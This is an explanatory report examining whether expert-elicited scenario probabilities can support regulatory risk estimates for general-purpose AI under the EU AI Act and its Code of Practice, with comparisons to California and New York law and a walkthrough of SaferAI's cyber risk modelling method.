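# Whether expert-elicited scenario probabilities can support regulatory risk decisions about general-purpose AI

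## What an elicited probability is, and why AI risk estimates depend on it

An elicited probability is a number for how strongly an expert believes something will happen, which an analyst obtains through planned questioning. Analysts have used such numbers in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies, usually because there were too few recorded events to calculate probabilities from how often they occurred. Researchers now use them to estimate the risks of general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can perform a wide range of tasks and are used in chatbots and coding agents.

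Suppose a provider, a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the market, reports a 0.5% chance per year that someone will use the model in an attack that kills more than a thousand people. No such attack has happened, and the figure comes from a panel of specialists. The report goes to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers. Its staff must decide how much to trust the number and whether it helps justify keeping the model on the market.

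Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which assumes that someone can estimate that probability. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, with effects that can spread at scale. Providers that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the July 2025 EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) commit to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk.

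The Act does not explain how to combine probability and severity. The simplest method is to multiply them, so that a 0.5% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths becomes an expected 50 deaths a year. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, object that multiplying can make an extreme but improbable harm look minor. They read the Act as putting severity before probability. Their argument draws on the Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, so it carries over to general-purpose models only by analogy, but their objection to multiplying applies fully to catastrophes.

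### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The word "probability" has two meanings, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. On the frequency interpretation, a probability is a proportion of actual cases. If 30 of 10,000 pumps failed last year, the yearly probability of failure is 0.3%. On the subjective interpretation, a probability measures a person's confidence. The classic way to make this precise is a bet. A person whose degree of belief in an event is 0.5% regards 50 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays €100 if the event occurs.

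Frequencies are a poor guide to the probability of events that happen once or never. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. A frequency also depends on which cases one counts. A man's chance of living to 80 differs depending on whether one groups him with men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and an AI-assisted attack likewise has no single natural grouping. Counting the years since capable models went on sale could give a very different answer from counting the groups that have tried to make a biological weapon.

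Degrees of belief avoid both problems but can allow wide disagreement. The most permissive version of the subjective view requires only that a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability and that the person update them properly on new evidence. An expert who starts at 0.5% and a colleague who starts at 20% can both meet these requirements, so a regulator needs some further test to choose between them.

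Working estimates usually combine historical data with expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research organisation SaferAI starts from historical rates of attacks without AI and asks experts how much a model of a given ability would change them. The historical part also involves a good deal of judgement. For the step at which a ransomware gang runs its own code on a small company's machines, SaferAI put the chance of success at 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%. It relied on vendors' statistics about security alerts and antivirus coverage, none of which measured how often gangs succeed at this step, and warned that the source material was weak.

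*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends openly treating elicited probabilities as degrees of belief, which analysts revise as test results and incidents come in. This seems the right way to read the provider's 0.5%, which summarizes what particular people believed at the time, given the evidence they had.

### Why frequency data are missing for AI

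Frequency data are counts of how often an event happened in a known number of comparable trials or years. For most AI risk scenarios (descriptions of a chain of events through which a model could contribute to a specific harm), the events have happened rarely or never, and the years are not comparable.

Murray and colleagues found too few incidents directly linked to AI systems to test their risk models. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report that incident collections suffer from selective reporting. They also report that the usual trackers of software vulnerabilities do not record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. They expect the comparison group to disappear too, because once most attackers use AI in some way, nobody will be able to observe how often attacks succeed without it.

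Comparability fails because models, attackers and defenders all keep changing. Developers replace their models within months, so a year with few incidents involving one model is weak evidence about its successor. Attackers, unlike a corroding pipe, choose their targets and change their methods when a defence works. Defenders adopt AI too, so the balance can shift in either direction. Murray and colleagues point out that model capabilities and attack statistics rise and fall together, which makes it hard to attribute a change in the statistics to a particular level of capability. Jackson and colleagues note that nuclear and aerospace engineers have an easier starting point because they can specify and bound the ways their systems fail.

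A record with no incidents is still some evidence about risk. Murray and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. That limit depends on how long the record is.

### What three years without an event can show

Take a scenario that has not occurred in three years, and treat each year as an independent trial with the same unknown probability *p*. The chance of three event-free years is then (1 − *p*)³. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

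(1 − *p*)³ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

Three clean years are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly probability as high as about 63%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, gives a shortcut for this calculation, the "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley: if none of *n* patients suffered a complication, its probability is at most 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The rule works only for large *n* (with three trials it gives 100%). By this rule, a provider would need about 600 clean years to support a figure of 0.5% a year from its record alone.

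The 63% is the highest value of *p* that the record cannot exclude, so it should not be taken as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire when used in a later decision. It also finds that "noninformative" priors, starting beliefs meant to be neutral, can give conflicting results. In the three-year case, a prior that gives every value of *p* equal weight leads to an average estimate of 20%, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, leads to 12.5%. Neither number reflects what people know about weapons, attackers or models. The article recommends putting that knowledge into the prior and being candid about the remaining uncertainty, and for AI scenarios this means asking experts.

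Three years without an event can leave a tenfold disagreement between experts almost unchanged. If the true yearly probability is 0.5%, the chance of three years without an event is 98.5%; if it is 5%, the chance is still about 86%. An expert who began by thinking the two values equally likely should end at roughly 53 to 47 in favour of the lower one.

A strict frequentist might say only that an event that has never occurred has an observed frequency of zero. Gasiola and colleagues argue that this reading could allow what they call "risk hacking". A provider that adopted it would report zero risk for every harm it had not observed, and would have a reason to collect less data.

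### How a structured elicitation works

Informally asking an expert for a number also produces a degree of belief, but in structured expert elicitation the analyst documents how the experts were selected and questioned, and how their answers were checked and combined. The oldest widely used form is the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. These let experts learn from one another's answers with less pressure to defer to the most senior expert.

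SaferAI uses a modified Delphi method called the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) explains how to use it. Much of the work comes before the investigate step.

The analyst begins by choosing the experts. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), which describes a trial of the protocol with 76 participants on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, cites research from many fields in which years of experience, self-rating and peer recommendation did not predict good judgement under uncertainty. Someone may know a subject thoroughly and still be bad at applying that knowledge to new circumstances or at expressing doubt in numbers. The protocol therefore calls for a diverse group.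 For AI the pool is small, since few people know both the models and, say, pathogen biology.

The question must also specify the event and the period. Gasiola and colleagues use the example of a 40% chance of rain, which might mean that it rains on 40% of such days, for 40% of the day, or over 40% of the area. The ambiguity matters more for AI because people use a model so often. If each conversation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to catastrophe, five billion independent conversations a year carry a risk of about 0.5%, the figure in the provider's report.

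Experts also need a common body of evidence. The EU's food-safety agency, EFSA, treats this as a separate document called an "evidence dossier", and its *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2024) included two courses on writing one. Practitioners disagree about how much evidence to include. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues supplied past data only where a question would have been unclear without it, because people tend to anchor on the first number they see. Murray and colleagues give experts as much as they can, including base rates, incident reports and similar historical cases. For AI, providing more evidence is probably better despite the risk of anchoring, because Jackson and colleagues observe that experts with no prior data struggle to give informed judgements at all.

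In IDEA's investigate stage, each expert studies the material alone and gives four numbers per quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. An expert on the provider's panel might answer 0.1%, 3%, 0.5% and 80%. The format is meant to reduce overconfidence by making experts consider the extremes before they commit to a best guess. SaferAI also asks for a written rationale.

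The analyst next shows the experts how their answers compare, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the largest disagreements. Some are resolved when two experts discover that they had read the question differently. Others arise because one expert knew about evidence that the other didn't. Each expert then gives a second estimate, again in private, and may keep the first one unchanged.

Finally, the analyst combines the second-round answers with a formula, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which describes using IDEA to forecast whether social-science findings would replicate, presents this as a deliberate feature of the protocol. The choice of formula can greatly change the result. If three experts answer 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%, the median is 0.5% and the mean is almost 1.9%.

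Eliciting probabilities from experts is slow. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) needed estimates of ten factors at five levels of model ability for a single scenario about ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert gave 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, over at least two rounds, and the process took weeks or months. If a provider is due to release its next model in that time, the panel's estimates may be out of date when they arrive.

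### Calibration

A careful procedure does not guarantee good estimates. The usual test is calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of many events a 10% probability, about 10% of them happen. Ranges can be tested in a similar way. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues count an expert as perfectly calibrated if the ranges the expert gives with 80% confidence contain the true value eight times out of ten.

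Well-calibrated experts can still give ranges too wide to be useful, so Hemming, Walshe and colleagues also score how narrow the ranges are and how close the best guesses come to the truth. Calibration also has to be measured over many answers, because a single outcome can hardly show that a forecast of 0.5% was wrong. Even if 200 independent events each had a 0.5% probability, there would be a 37% chance that none of them happened. There are not 200 comparable AI catastrophes to forecast, so analysts have to test experts on other questions that can be answered sooner and assume that the skill carries over.

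### Permission, accuracy and sufficiency

To judge the provider's 0.5% estimate, the AI Office has to know whether EU law lets a provider base a risk estimate on expert belief, whether such estimates tend to be accurate, and whether even an accurate one is enough to call the risk acceptable.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for state-of-the-art methods without saying which methods qualify. A provider could therefore follow a permitted procedure and still produce an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten. A panel could also correctly estimate a 0.5% yearly chance of a thousand deaths, and the AI Office could reasonably conclude that this chance is too high.

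## What EU and US rules require of a risk estimate

The AI Act contains little about how to estimate a risk, so whether a provider may base its 0.5% estimate on expert belief depends mostly on the Code. Because the Code is voluntary, its legal force matters as much as its wording.

### From the Act to the Code

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk without requiring a number for either probability or severity. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project with Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the puzzle that the word "risk" implies quantification, yet the Act also applies it to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative view. A provider can count deaths or financial losses, but it has no agreed unit for damage to freedom of expression.

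The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is even less specific. In the European Commission's text of the Act, it covers negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a harm can qualify before it has happened. The Act sets no probability at which a harm becomes foreseeable. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises uncertainty here instead of resolving it, which leaves systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category.

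The duty itself is in Article 55(1), which applies to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that this class includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations of computation. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the article as it stood after the amendments of July 2026. Point (a) requires providers to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Point (b) requires them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", but sets no standard for the assessment. Neither point mentions estimating a probability, although the definition in Article 3(2) implies that assessing a risk includes considering how likely the harm is.

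The Code turns this general duty into specific steps. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories, but not Meta. It also lists xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A provider that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55(1) and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Signatories can leave at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

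Lawyers disagree about what a provider gains by signing the Code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that complying with the Code gives a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law would treat the provider as compliant unless someone showed otherwise. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says it does not, and the text of the Act supports this view. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical standard adopted at the EU's request) is published, but it reserves the presumption of conformity for providers that follow such a standard.

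*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also states, in its first objective, that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find a provider's assessment inadequate under Article 55(1) even if the provider followed the Code's estimation step exactly.

Signing the Code probably matters more in practice than this suggests. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A signatory's estimate therefore has to satisfy the Code's wording first.

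### The duty to estimate

Measure 3.4, the central provision, requires signatories to estimate probability and severity using "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods". The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and may take the form of a risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution or another adequate format.

Samwald and colleagues give three examples:

- a qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical";
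- a qualitative matrix, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high";
- a quantitative matrix, with a percentage range for probability and a range in euros for damage.

Only the third example contains numbers. The provider's 0.5% could appear there as a range, perhaps 0.1% to 3%, next to a range for the damage. It could also appear in the second example as "unlikely", but the Code does not define that word, so a provider whose panel answered 0.5% and another whose panel answered 20% could both use it. The first example is even less informative. A reader cannot tell from a single word such as "moderate" whether the provider expects a rare disaster or a frequent nuisance, and so probably could not recover the two quantities that the measure requires.

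Measure 3.4 is stricter about inputs. The estimate must take into account at least what the provider learned when it identified and analysed the risk, and what it knows about serious incidents. If a panel supplies the estimate, its evidence dossier would need to include at least this information. Experts who never saw the model's test results could offer an opinion about AI and terrorism in general, but that alone would not satisfy the Code.

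The Code explicitly mentions expert judgement one step earlier, in Measure 3.1, which requires providers to gather "model-independent information". The Code defines this as information that is not tied to a specific model but can inform the assessment of several. The suggested methods include web searches, literature reviews, historical incident data, forecasts of general trends, and "expert interviews and/or panels". The list is illustrative, so consulting experts is optional.

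Measure 3.1 gives only limited support to elicited probabilities, because it treats experts as a source of background knowledge. A panel might tell a provider how many groups have tried to make biological weapons and why most of them failed, without giving a probability for the provider's own model. Measure 3.4 neither names expert elicitation as a method for producing the final estimate nor excludes it. It does require providers to use the information they gathered under Measure 3.1, so a panel's views can properly inform the estimate. Whether a panel may also supply the estimate depends on whether its procedure counts as state of the art.

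Measure 3.3, which comes between information gathering and risk estimation, requires providers to model risks, again using at least state-of-the-art methods, and to build on the scenarios they have already developed for each risk. The Code's glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, so a diagram of the steps in an attack would qualify even without numbers. SaferAI's risk models go further by giving each step a value and combining the values into an estimate of harm. This connects the pathways in Measure 3.3 to the probability required by Measure 3.4, which the Code leaves to the provider to do.

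### Forecasts of the next risk tier

The Code also requires an estimate of timing. Signatories define systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk described in terms of what a model can do. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), they must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify it by stating their assumptions and uncertainties. They may also consider surveys, aggregate forecasts and other estimates produced with other providers.

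When these forecasts come from the judgement of a provider's staff or outside specialists, they are in effect elicited probabilities. Unlike the 0.5%, most of them will soon prove right or wrong. Ten providers that each made one forecast a year for each of four risks would produce 40 forecasts a year. Many would be right or wrong together, since progress at one company tends to resemble progress at the others, but a few years of forecasts would still provide some evidence of the forecasters' calibration.

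On 27 March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories established and the AI Office chairs, discussed how to make such forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants considered combining different companies' estimates into an industry-wide view that they could update regularly and use in risk assessments. Research organisations presented their own approaches to forecasting and risk evaluation. Participants left the methods to further work.

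An industry view would help a provider whose staff were unusually optimistic or pessimistic, but it would not be enough by itself. Measure 1.1(2)(c) concerns when a particular signatory will pass its own next tier, and a company two years ahead of its rivals will pass it well before the industry's median date. Providers also define their own tiers and judge whether a model has reached them, so a provider could make a poor forecast look better by interpreting the test results favorably. Even an honest record of good forecasts would mainly show skill at predicting what models can do, not how often people will use those abilities to cause harm.

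### Strict standards for tests, few for estimates

The Code regulates model evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do) in far more detail than it regulates risk estimates. The table below compares the two.

| | Model evaluation | Estimate of probability and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Method | At least state of the art | At least state of the art |
| Quality standard | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | No separate standard |
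| Qualifications | Examples include a relevant PhD or three years of relevant work | None listed |
| Outside involvement | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | No requirement |
| Material for the AI Office | All relevant results, the scoring method and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | The estimate and a justification of the risks described |

The three quality standards are internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity requires results to be as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting. Samwald and colleagues suggest that providers show this through large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, controls for confounding variables and repeated runs under different conditions. External validity concerns whether a result is a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility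 means that others can obtain consistent results from the same data, methods and conditions. The Code suggests that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Suppose a provider's test finds that its model raises beginners' success rate in laboratory work from 10% to 30%. The Code's standards give the AI Office good reason to trust those two figures. To turn them into a yearly probability of an attack, someone must judge how many people would try, how many could obtain the materials, and how many the police would stop. The Code has no comparable standards for these judgements, though an error in them could easily be larger than any error in the test.

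Some of this difference is unavoidable because nobody can rerun a year, as they could a laboratory test, to see how often an attack happens.

The Code could still have set standards for the procedure, but it does not specifically require providers to disclose how they chose the experts, whether those experts work for them, or what each one answered before and after discussion. Nor does it specifically require them to test a form of reproducibility by giving the same questions and evidence to a second panel. If that panel answered 5% where the first had answered 0.5%, the AI Office would learn that the result depended heavily on who took part.

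Two provisions concern the accuracy of risk assessments. When a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, its safety margin must take into account uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", though no provision requires anyone to compile that history. Measure 7.6 requires a provider to update its report to the AI Office when there are reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. Such grounds include new evidence that the assessment is materially inaccurate. Applying either provision depends on someone recognising an inaccurate assessment, but neither gives a method for doing so.

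The Code's long passages on "model elicitation" describe techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities during a test, such as giving it better tools or more computing time. They do not apply to questioning experts.

### The meaning of "state of the art"

Because there are so few specific rules, compliance depends mostly on what "state of the art" means. The Code's glossary defines it as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Best practice is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks. Together, the definitions imply that providers cannot make a method state of the art just by agreeing to use it. If every large provider rated its risks "moderate" after an internal meeting, this method might become best practice, but it would not necessarily satisfy Measure 3.4.

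Neither the Act nor the Code specifies who decides which methods are state of the art, how to decide, or how to settle competing claims. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the think tank The Future Society, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out this gap. They argue that scientific discussion among scholars, civil society and independent experts should establish the state of the art, rather than provider practice alone. Under their proposal, the AI Office would then assess proposed methods, with help from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts, and announce which ones met the standard.

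This fits the glossary better than treating the leading companies' practice as the standard. It also suits the people who wrote the memo, some of whom develop risk-management methods. Henry Papadatos, for instance, co-wrote both the memo and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, which favours the open use of elicited probabilities. A wider community of experts may not agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management remains limited, so experts often have little evidence for comparing one method with another.

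Drawing on precedents in EU law, the memo proposes three tests: availability, proportionality and verifiability. Elicited probabilities do well on availability. It is unclear how well they do on proportionality, and they do well on verifiability only if the provider discloses a good deal.

A method is available if providers can feasibly adopt it now. Structured elicitation meets this test, since analysts have used the Delphi method for decades and SaferAI has applied the IDEA protocol to AI-assisted cyberattacks. SaferAI's design also partly addresses the problem of delay, because its experts gave estimates for five levels of model ability. A provider could test a new model, place it at one of those levels and use the existing estimates, at least until attackers or defences had changed too much.

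Proportionality means balancing a method's effectiveness against its burden. SaferAI's ransomware scenario required 50 best guesses from each expert. Every signatory to the Code must consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Two scenarios of the same size for each risk would require 400 best guesses, and few experts could answer questions on all four subjects. A large provider can afford this, but the experts' time is scarcer than its money. In its summary of the memo, The Future Society (2026) adds that precaution justifies more demanding measures where risks are uncertain or elevated, which favours using elicitation for catastrophic risks. The legal text alone cannot settle whether elicitation is proportionate, because its effectiveness depends on how accurate the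 resulting figures are.

The third test, verifiability, requires that claims be open to independent scrutiny through transparent documentation and, where empirical testing is involved, reproducible results. If a provider disclosed the panel's questions, evidence, individual answers, written reasons and formula, outsiders could check the arithmetic and question the reasoning, and a second panel could repeat the exercise. A provider that disclosed only a median of 0.5% would fail, because nobody could see whether one of three experts had answered 5%. Some evidence about biological weapons is too dangerous to publish, but the provider could still show it to the AI Office. Even with full disclosure, outsiders could verify only how the panel reached its figure, which might still be wrong.

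The proposal is somewhat circular. The Future Society lists expert elicitation, alongside peer review and independent reproduction, as a way to validate a claim that a method is state of the art, so experts could certify a method whose results also rest on expert opinion. That would be acceptable if they relied on studies of how accurate such methods have been, but much less so if they only reported their confidence in one another.

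Until the AI Office rules on a method, the provider has to justify it. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a justification for any state-of-the-art method they rely on and to give it to the AI Office on request. A provider that used a panel or a one-word score would have to explain why it chose that method over the alternatives.

### Precaution where data are lacking

The precautionary principle is broadly the idea that authorities may act against a serious danger before the science is complete. Recital (g) of the Code recognises its importance, particularly for systemic risks that nobody can yet assess fully because scientific data are missing or too poor. Most of the catastrophes for which a provider might consult experts are risks of this kind.

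The recital's only specific conclusion is that providers should consider where current trends in adoption and in research and development are heading when they identify systemic risks. A provider therefore should not omit a risk just because today's models are too weak to cause the harm or because the harm has not happened yet. This helps prevent "risk hacking", Gasiola and colleagues' term for reporting unobserved harms as zero risk.

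The recital gives less guidance on the estimate itself. It does not require providers to choose the highest figure in a range, or to double a panel's answer as a precaution. Nor does it forbid them to use judgement where data are missing, which would be strange because judgement is often all they have. It does make it harder to treat a low figure as conclusive. Under Recital (a), appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by less advanced means, and a panel's estimate of a 0.5% yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack does not rule it out.

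### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It does not define "material" as a percentage. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, and summaries of their assessments when they release a new model. A developer could comply by describing capability thresholds and test results, without estimating the chance of an attack.

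SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in any risk figure they choose to publish, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that published 0.5% when its own panel had estimated 5% would struggle to rely on that exception. A developer that honestly reported the result of a badly run panel would be in a stronger position, though a court might still ask whether it was reasonable to trust that result.

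New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It prohibited releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so developers would have had to judge how much risk was reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced most of its text with duties modelled on California's. Like SB 53, the amended Act requires developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks but does not require a probability. Neither state has an equivalent of Measure 3.4.

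### Whether the Code demands a number

The list of formats in Measure 3.4 expressly permits qualitative estimates, so on its own it does not require a numerical one. The best argument for a stricter reading relies on the words "state-of-the-art risk estimation methods". If the most advanced methods now produce numbers, a provider that reports only "moderate" has arguably not used one of those methods. Recital (i) gives this argument some support, since it calls for the Code to be read in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

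The stricter reading goes too far. The drafters gave a one-word score as an example of an estimate, which would be pointless if the same measure ruled it out. A more natural reading is that the list of formats governs how a provider may express its estimate, while the state-of-the-art requirement governs how it reaches one. On this reading, the AI Office could not reject "moderate" merely because it is a word, but could reject it if the provider had no adequate method for reaching it or could not explain which probability and severity it summarised.

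The same reading allows an elicited probability. A 0.5% estimate from a documented panel satisfies the wording if the panel considered the information that Measure 3.4 requires and the provider can defend the procedure as state of the art. If three employees came up with the 0.5% in a casual conversation, the format would still be permitted, but the provider would have great difficulty defending the method.

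Measure 3.4 requires providers to estimate risk, with no exception for harms that lack frequency data. A provider that writes "unlikely" about an attack that has never happened is also reporting someone's degree of belief.

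## How expert judgements are turned into a risk estimate

A provider that decides to report a numerical risk estimate can ask its experts directly how likely the catastrophe is, or it can ask them about the separate factors of a risk model, as SaferAI does, and calculate the harm from their answers.

An invented case shows the arithmetic. Twenty criminal groups each attempt five cyberattacks a year. Every attack has to get through four steps, whose chances of success are 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.25, and each attack that gets through all four costs its victim €2 million:

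20 × 5 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25) × €2 million = €6 million a year.

Three of the 100 attempts succeed. Almost all the difficulty is in finding the seven numbers to multiply.

### The SaferAI method

The first of the method's six steps is to choose the scenarios. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, types of target and methods of attack, which gives 560 possible combinations. Records of past incidents help to cut the list down, and the remaining choices depend on judgements about which combinations are realistic and where AI would help attackers most. This selection favours attacks that have happened before. Murray and colleagues accept that bias because they look only 12 months ahead and expect wholly new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk in that time. Their argument is weaker for the catastrophes that most concern regulators, since many of those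 would be the first of their kind.

The second step splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. SaferAI then breaks down the chance of success by stage of the attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' objectives. Typical stages are getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and moving from one machine to another.

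How finely to divide a scenario into questions is a matter of judgement. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a test of an AI model. But a detailed model leaves out attack routes that nobody has written down, while an expert who answers a broad question can allow for them. In the invented case, a second, unmodelled route with the same 3% chance of success would nearly double the yearly harm if attackers could try both. Experts who answer narrow questions may also each picture a different attack, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could really happen.

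The third step sets a baseline, meaning a value for every factor in a world where attackers get no real benefit from AI. This step uses the most data, including police reports, incident histories and security companies' statistics. The data have large gaps, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. SaferAI fills the gaps with its own estimates and has an outside specialist review each baseline.

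SaferAI tested this review once. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but some of his objections were mild. For example, SaferAI had raised the attackers' chance of running their own code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, a 1.7-fold increase. The reviewer suggested 60%, most of the way back to the original number, but described the figures as only "probably a little high".

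In the fourth step, SaferAI picks measurable indicators of what an AI model can do, which in practice are benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It looks for benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered, that other researchers accept, and whose tasks resemble part of the attack. The scores are data, but it takes judgement to decide whether they indicate anything about real attacks.

Even interpreting a benchmark score involves judgement, as SaferAI's use of BountyBench shows. BountyBench consists of real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. A language model ranked 47 of its tasks by difficulty, and a specialist checked part of the ranking. The best system for which SaferAI had detailed results, an OpenAI coding agent, had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. But the experts were asked about an imaginary model that could solve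 every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. To fit the agent's results to this model, SaferAI added up the five ranks, which gave 113. Because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, it treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. SaferAI calls the procedure imperfect.

The fifth step is elicitation under the IDEA protocol. A benchmark task represents each of the five levels of ability. For each task, the experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to the AI model is to succeed at a given stage if that task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. "Reliably" means more than nine times out of ten. The 0.4 in the invented case might be a panel's answer for a model of middling ability, up from 0.3 without AI. The link from benchmark score to success rate is entirely the experts'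 judgement, since nobody has measured it.

Finally, SaferAI turns the answers into probability distributions and combines them by simulation. For each probability, it fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1, to the expert's best guess and range. For quantities such as damage it uses a related curve, the PERT distribution, whose mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6,

where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the fitted lower and upper limits. If an expert's best guess for the damage is €2 million and the limits are €1 million and €9 million, the mean is €3 million. A long upper tail can therefore raise the estimate by half without any change in the best guess.

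The computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the yearly harm. It repeats this many times (Monte Carlo simulation). The result is a spread of possible values for the average yearly harm, which reflects the experts' uncertainty about the factors. It does not show how much the harm would vary by chance from one year to the next. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates total risk where a few enormous losses account for much of the harm, and recommend modelling such losses separately.

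This last step adds no new evidence. The analyst also chooses the shape of the curves and decides to weight the experts equally. Running the simulation a million times does not improve the experts' answers.

### Nine cyberattack scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios and measures harm in dollars per year. The scenarios range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's top cyber unit stealing weapons designs. Those in between include data theft, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of electricity networks.

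Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for it, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used an experimental substitute for the expert panel, prompting Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human specialist then checked all the simulated experts' values for implausible ones.

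Each factor depended on one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench was used for factors that involve exploiting working software. Some factors depend on the ability to deceive or pressure people, which neither benchmark tests. When the human experts discussed whether AI would make victims more likely to pay a ransom, many found it hard to draw any conclusion from a model's skill at hacking puzzles.

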